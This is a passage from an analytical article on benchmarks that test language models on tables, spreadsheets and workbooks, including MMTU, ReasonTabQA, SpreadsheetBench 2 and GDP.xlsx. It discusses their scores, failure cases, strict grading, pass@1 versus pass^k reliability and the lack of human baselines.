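Conflicting evidence was again the hardest category, but the models got 28% of those pairs right, compared with a refusal score of 0.46% for conflicts in tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a refusal score of only 7% on tables, correctly stopped in 65% of the tasks where it should have. The tasks themselves probably explain much of this difference. In one example, the user explicitly asks the agent to check a document's date against a register, which prompts it to look for a mismatch, while a user who asks for the total of a column gives the model no such hint.

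Noticing a problem was often not enough here either. Among failures where the agent could discover the problem only while working, 74% came after a tool had shown it the relevant information. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models stop more often when a table contradicts itself.

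## Professional table tasks and whole workbooks

At work, a table is usually part of a larger file whose creator assumed readers would be familiar with it. Suppose the revenue table is the first sheet of a workbook. A second sheet lists the company's shops and their leases, with canceled leases in red. According to a comment on South's 72, the figure leaves out a shop that moved to North, and a filter hides every shop that opened before 2020.

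A manager might ask which leases in a workbook must be renewed this year. A correct answer lists every such lease and no others. A program that loads only the cell values will still read hidden rows, but it will lose comments and text color. If a comment or red text marks the leases that have ended, the program may include them in its answer.

### Twenty-five kinds of table work

*MMTU* tests single tables more often than whole files, but it covers much more of what data engineers and analysts do than earlier benchmarks. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, searched two decades of computer science publications for tasks with one correct answer. They assembled 28,136 questions in 25 tasks from 52 existing datasets. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, scored 69.6% overall, but its scores differed widely between categories:

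| Category | Example of a task | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Table understanding | Finding a cell in a large table | 92.9% |
| Table matching | Deciding whether two rows describe the same product | 91.6% |
| Table question answering | Answering a question or checking a statement | 89.5% |
| Table joins | Finding the columns that link several tables | 76.0% |
| Code from a request | Writing a database query | 71.1% |
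| Column relationships | Discovering that one column is calculated from others | 64.8% |
| Table transformation | Writing a program that turns one table into another | 63.1% |
| Knowledge-base mapping | Linking a cell to an entry in a knowledge base | 61.2% |
| Column transformation | Predicting the formula that belongs in a cell | 52.1% |
| Data cleaning | Filling in a missing value | 51.1% |

GPT-5 would seem to have almost mastered tables on a benchmark with only the third category, but the categories aren't equally strict. A model can guess correctly fairly often whether two rows match, but it will almost never guess a missing value correctly. In one cleaning task, a model identified the right person but got no credit because it filled in "D. H. McFadden" instead of "David Henry McFadden", and the rest of the column used full names.

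The researchers also read a sample of ten errors from each task and attributed 38% of them to misunderstanding the table, 28% to reasoning or coding, and 18% to false or invented facts. In one case, a model chose the right operation but counted the sixth column as the fifth.

The strongest models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, did about equally well with Markdown, CSV and JSON, but HTML gave worse results, unlike in *OfficeQA Pro*. Models without extended reasoning did best with JSON. Shuffling the columns lowered accuracy more than shuffling the rows, even though the researchers left the first three columns in place.

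In July 2026, the MMTU leaderboard still had no entries later than October 2025, so it contains no scores for current models.

### Tables from industry

Scores also tend to be lower when the tables come from companies and public agencies instead of Wikipedia. *ReasonTabQA* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,932 Chinese and English tables from 30 fields, such as car manufacturing and supply chains. Many have nested headers or belong to files with several sheets. GPT-4o wrote questions about the tables, and human annotators kept 5,523 that were clear and had a single answer.

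The best of 29 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 67.6%. It scored 91.3% on WikiTableQuestions and 88.4% on HiTab, but only 71.8% on MiMoTable, an older benchmark made from spreadsheets. Spreadsheets in general may therefore be harder for it than the tables in the usual research datasets.

Accuracy fell on tables with a more complex structure, from 70.2% to 62.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 66.3% to 47.2% for GPT-5.2, which ran without extended reasoning. GPT-5.2's drop is too large to be just chance, but Gemini 3 Pro's could be, because there may have been only 57 questions on complex tables. Several models' percentages for those tables match whole numbers of correct answers out of 57.

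Pan and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on part of their data. Its score rose by 12 points to 61.9%, above GPT-5.2's 59.5%. On four other benchmarks it gained only 5 or 6 points, so about half of the improvement probably came from learning patterns specific to this dataset.

### Editing a workbook

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) requires a model to return a finished workbook instead of an answer. Finance professionals built complete workbooks from company filings, then created 321 tasks by removing parts of the workbooks, inserting errors, or writing instructions for a chart. The workbooks have 11.8 sheets on average, and a typical task involves changing almost 600 cells.

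The researchers report two scores. One is the share of the cells needing a change that end up with the right value. The other is the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook is right, including the cells that the model should have left alone. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models from early 2026:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Average cells to change | Cells right | Tasks entirely right |
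|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 97 | 66 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial modeling | 100 | 1,165 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 100 | 657 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Charts | 24 | 88 | – | 62.5% |

The scoring rule for charts is more lenient. The paper defines the score as the average share of an expert's criteria that a chart meets. But according to the benchmark's website (*SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues), a chart counts as correct if it meets more than 70% of the criteria. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which fits the website's rule.

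In financial modeling, the gap between 89.7% and 34% is smaller than independent errors would produce. If each of 1,165 cells had a separate 10% chance of being wrong, no workbook would ever be entirely right. Errors in a workbook come in groups, since one bad formula also spoils the cells that depend on it. If the 34 successful workbooks had all their cells right, the other 66 must have averaged

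(89.7 − 34) / 0.66 ≈ 84%.

A workbook like this can be more dangerous than an obviously broken one, because most of the figures a reader checks will be correct.

Debugging was hardest because the instructions didn't include the location or type of the errors. Claude restored about 87% of the affected cells when the error was a wrong sign, but only 18% when formulas returned an error message such as "#REF!", whose cause may be on another sheet.

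An automated analysis attributed most of Claude's failures to inspecting too little of the workbook or choosing the wrong cells. In one banking model, Claude wrote standard formulas, such as equity divided by the number of shares, but they pointed to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the cells were right. *MBABench* (2026), another benchmark of spreadsheet work in finance, also reports that performance drops significantly as tasks get harder.

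Short spreadsheet tasks are much closer to being solved. The first version of SpreadsheetBench used questions from Excel forums, and most of the questions involve one or two sheets. In *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, Sigurðarson (2026) reports that his company's agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 5, scored 91.25% on a verified set of 400 of these questions.

### Answering a colleague's request

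*GDP.xlsx*, from the data company Surge AI, tests whether a model can find and understand what is in a file. The model answers in a written message, and any files it creates don't count. Professionals in 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and insurance, wrote 70 requests about 58 workbooks and 12 CSV files. The files range from a few dozen filled cells to more than 300,000.

The requests read like messages to a colleague. One is for the location and number of a power cabinet, and gives the first letters of its code. The workbook has about 16,000 filled cells, and the request doesn't specify where to look. Of the 70 requests, 58 contain neither "tab" nor "sheet".

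The researchers list eight demands that a request can make. Most requests combine several of them:

| Demand | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applying rules and conditions | 50 | Counting only contracts whose notice period is still open |
| Linking sheets | 41 | Applying a rule on one sheet to records on another |
| Calculating in several steps | 29 | Working out compound growth |
| Choosing the authoritative source | 24 | Noticing that a summary total leaves out a row |
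| Reading structure and format | 21 | Treating struck-through records differently |
| Following a set format for the answer | 15 | Using named columns or a fixed number of sentences |
| Questioning the premise or abstaining | 14 | Pointing out that a figure in the request is wrong |
| Cleaning the data | 8 | Merging two spellings of one name before counting |

Each model worked as an agent with Python, spreadsheet software and a tool for reading text in images. It made five attempts at each request, with up to an hour and 200 turns per attempt.

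### Grading with a rubric

No single reference text can cover all acceptable answers to such a request, so the authors wrote a rubric, or list of yes-or-no criteria, for each request. There are 791 criteria in total, about 11 per request. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion. It can open the workbook to check a claim, but it can't give credit for anything missing from the answer.

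For example, one request concerns a medical data dictionary, a file that explains the codes on a set of forms. The user wants the codes for patients who haven't left home in over four weeks, for patients with arthritis, or for both. Eight codes are about being housebound, and separate criteria require the answer to include all eight and to include no others. A further criterion requires the answer to mention that the first form has no field for arthritis, even though the user didn't explicitly ask for that information.

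An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Averaging over the criteria would be misleading because many of them only forbid an error or apply only if the answer mentions something. By the published counts, an empty answer would meet 263 of the 791 criteria (33%) but pass none of the requests, since every rubric has at least one criterion that requires some content.

Under the strict rule, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1%. None of the other 17 model configurations exceeded 25%, and the median was 19.3%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this ability is improving quickly.

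### Four failed attempts

The paper examines four failures in detail. In each of them, the file contained the missing evidence:

| Request | Model | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancies whose rent may soon change | Muse Spark 1.3 | It listed six of nine. The other three qualified through a break clause, which was on another sheet. |
| Codes in the medical data dictionary | GPT-6 Astra | It gave three of the eight housebound codes and didn't mention the missing arthritis field. |
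| Location of the power cabinet | Gemini 3.8 Flash | It named a different cabinet. The right one appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet. |
| Products ready for production | GPT-6 Astra | It recommended two products, but only one had clearance. |

Every tenancy and code in the first two answers was correct, but the lists were incomplete. A reader who checked each item would have found no mistake, and would have noticed the omissions only by searching the workbook again.

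In the last case, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification, although another sheet did. This is the opposite of the typical failure in TrustDABench, where models calculated a result even though the evidence was missing. A model that reported missing information more often might do better on TrustDABench and still make this mistake, because it can't know that information is missing until it has searched the whole workbook.

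All of this evidence was accessible, since a few lines of Python can list every sheet, comment, filter and image in a workbook. But four examples can't show how common each kind of failure is, and the researchers don't classify the other failures.

### How to read a score of 38.3%

A strict score makes a model look worse than its individual statements are because small error rates compound, as they do in calculations that use many cells. A model that meets each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of requests with eleven criteria (0.92¹¹ ≈ 0.40). It would pass 78% of requests with three criteria, the fewest in any rubric, and 8% of requests with thirty, the most.

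Real criteria aren't independent, since a model that overlooks a sheet may fail several at once, so Gemini 4 Argon's true rate per criterion could be well below 92%. The strict score is still the more useful one for someone who will act on an answer without checking it, though an answer that meets ten of eleven criteria may save a lot of work for someone who plans to check it anyway.

The choice of tasks also lowers the score, because each author started from a kind of work in which leading models had already failed. Gemini could therefore satisfy ordinary requests about a workbook much more often than 38.3% of the time. Such tasks are good for comparing strong models and finding their weaknesses. However, the paper doesn't report how many tasks the authors tried before finding failures, so nobody can correct the score for this selection.

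Seventy requests are also a small sample. The paper reports a standard error of up to 5.8 points for Gemini's score, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 50%. Gemini's 8-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 may be partly luck, but its 19-point lead over the median is more reliable. The five attempts per request make each request's score more precise but don't enlarge the sample of requests.

Another rule can favor slow models. The researchers exclude attempts that time out after an hour instead of counting them as failures. A model that passed two attempts, failed two and timed out on the fifth would therefore score 50% on that request instead of 40%.

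The publisher, Surge AI, also has a commercial interest. It sells labeled data to AI developers, according to Contrary Research's company profile, *Surge AI*. A benchmark with low scores supports the argument Surge AI makes on its website, that easy benchmarks no longer separate the best models and that the useful ones come from people with deep expertise, which the company sells.

This doesn't show that the scores are wrong, but it is a reason to want outside checks. Surge AI has published the testing software and three of the tasks, but it keeps the other 67 secret to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check them for faulty criteria.

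Artificial Analysis, an outside group, has run models on a similar Surge AI benchmark about PDF documents. In its *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, the best model met all criteria in 33.4% of cases. This shows that low scores don't depend on Surge AI running the test. But Surge AI wrote the tasks and criteria, so the result is not an independent check on how it chose them.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

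The strict score in *GDP.xlsx* is a form of pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Someone who uses a model for the same job every week also needs to know pass^k, the probability that all of *k* attempts succeed. The pass@k metric is much more lenient because it requires only one success in *k* attempts.

Gemini 4 Argon's pass@1 of 38.3% on *GDP.xlsx* is compatible with very different values of pass^5. If the model always passed the same 38.3% of requests and always failed the rest, its pass^5 would also be 38.3%. If it had a 38.3% chance of passing each request, its pass^5 would be 0.383⁵, or about 0.8%. Users could learn which requests they can safely leave to the model in the first case, but would have to check every answer in the second. Surge AI's ranking uses only pass@1, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

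Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both for 18 recent models. Their test isn't about tables. It consists of simple tasks, most of them with pictures, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. There are 136 families of four closely related prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times. If *c* of *n* answers to a prompt are correct, the estimates are

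pass@1 = *c* / *n* and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *a*. With five correct answers out of six, pass@1 is 83%, but pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the pass^4 of the four prompts in a family gives family pass^4, the estimated probability that all sixteen attempts succeed.

These are the results for the five best models:

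| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 for one prompt | pass^4 for a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The five models average 85.8% in the last column. If each attempt had failed independently 3% of the time, the average would have been about 61% (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is higher because failures tend to recur on the same prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's first two columns are almost equal, so when it got a prompt wrong, it usually got it wrong every time.

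Asking such a model the same question again will therefore rarely expose a mistake, but asking a slightly different version is more likely to. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four prompts. The model solved the other three every time, so the failure usually didn't mean that it lacked the skill.

These percentages don't apply directly to tables. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and the models had no tools. The researchers also kept only prompts that had caused at least one failure among a group of mostly older models. But the same arithmetic applies to any task, and a workbook request with eleven criteria gives a model many more chances to fail than a request to count mugs.

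### Human baselines

Finance experts scored about 87% to 91% on the older benchmarks of financial tables. No human score appears to exist for the newer ones. The papers on MMTU, ReasonTabQA, SpreadsheetBench 2 and GDP.xlsx describe people checking the questions or answers, but none reports how many tasks people would get right under the same rules as the models.

In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, two finance professionals tried to solve each task without seeing the reference workbook. When their results differed from the reference, the researchers revised or dropped the task. Of the 321 tasks in the final set, 225 passed this review in the first round. A task could fail because of faulty instructions or files, so this 70% pass rate doesn't measure the experts' accuracy.

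*GDP.xlsx* has no human score, so the 38.3% result doesn't show that models are worse at this work than people. A professional who had never seen the workbook might also overlook a tenancy hidden by a filter, or see no need to mention that a form lacks a field for arthritis. Someone who uses the file every day would probably do much better, but they have knowledge the model isn't given.

Kelly and colleagues did test people on their simple tasks. Four raters answered each family's original prompt using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. All five models in the table have a higher pass@1. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four raters solved. Before this and other filtering, the raters got 80.3% right. Each rater answered a prompt only once, so there is no human pass^4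 to compare with the models'.

According to Epoch AI, the GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which produce work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field ranks a model's work against a human professional's without knowing which is which. Only five of the tasks involve financial spreadsheets, according to *MBABench*. The ranking is also relative, so a model can win with a workbook that contains errors if the expert prefers it to the human's.
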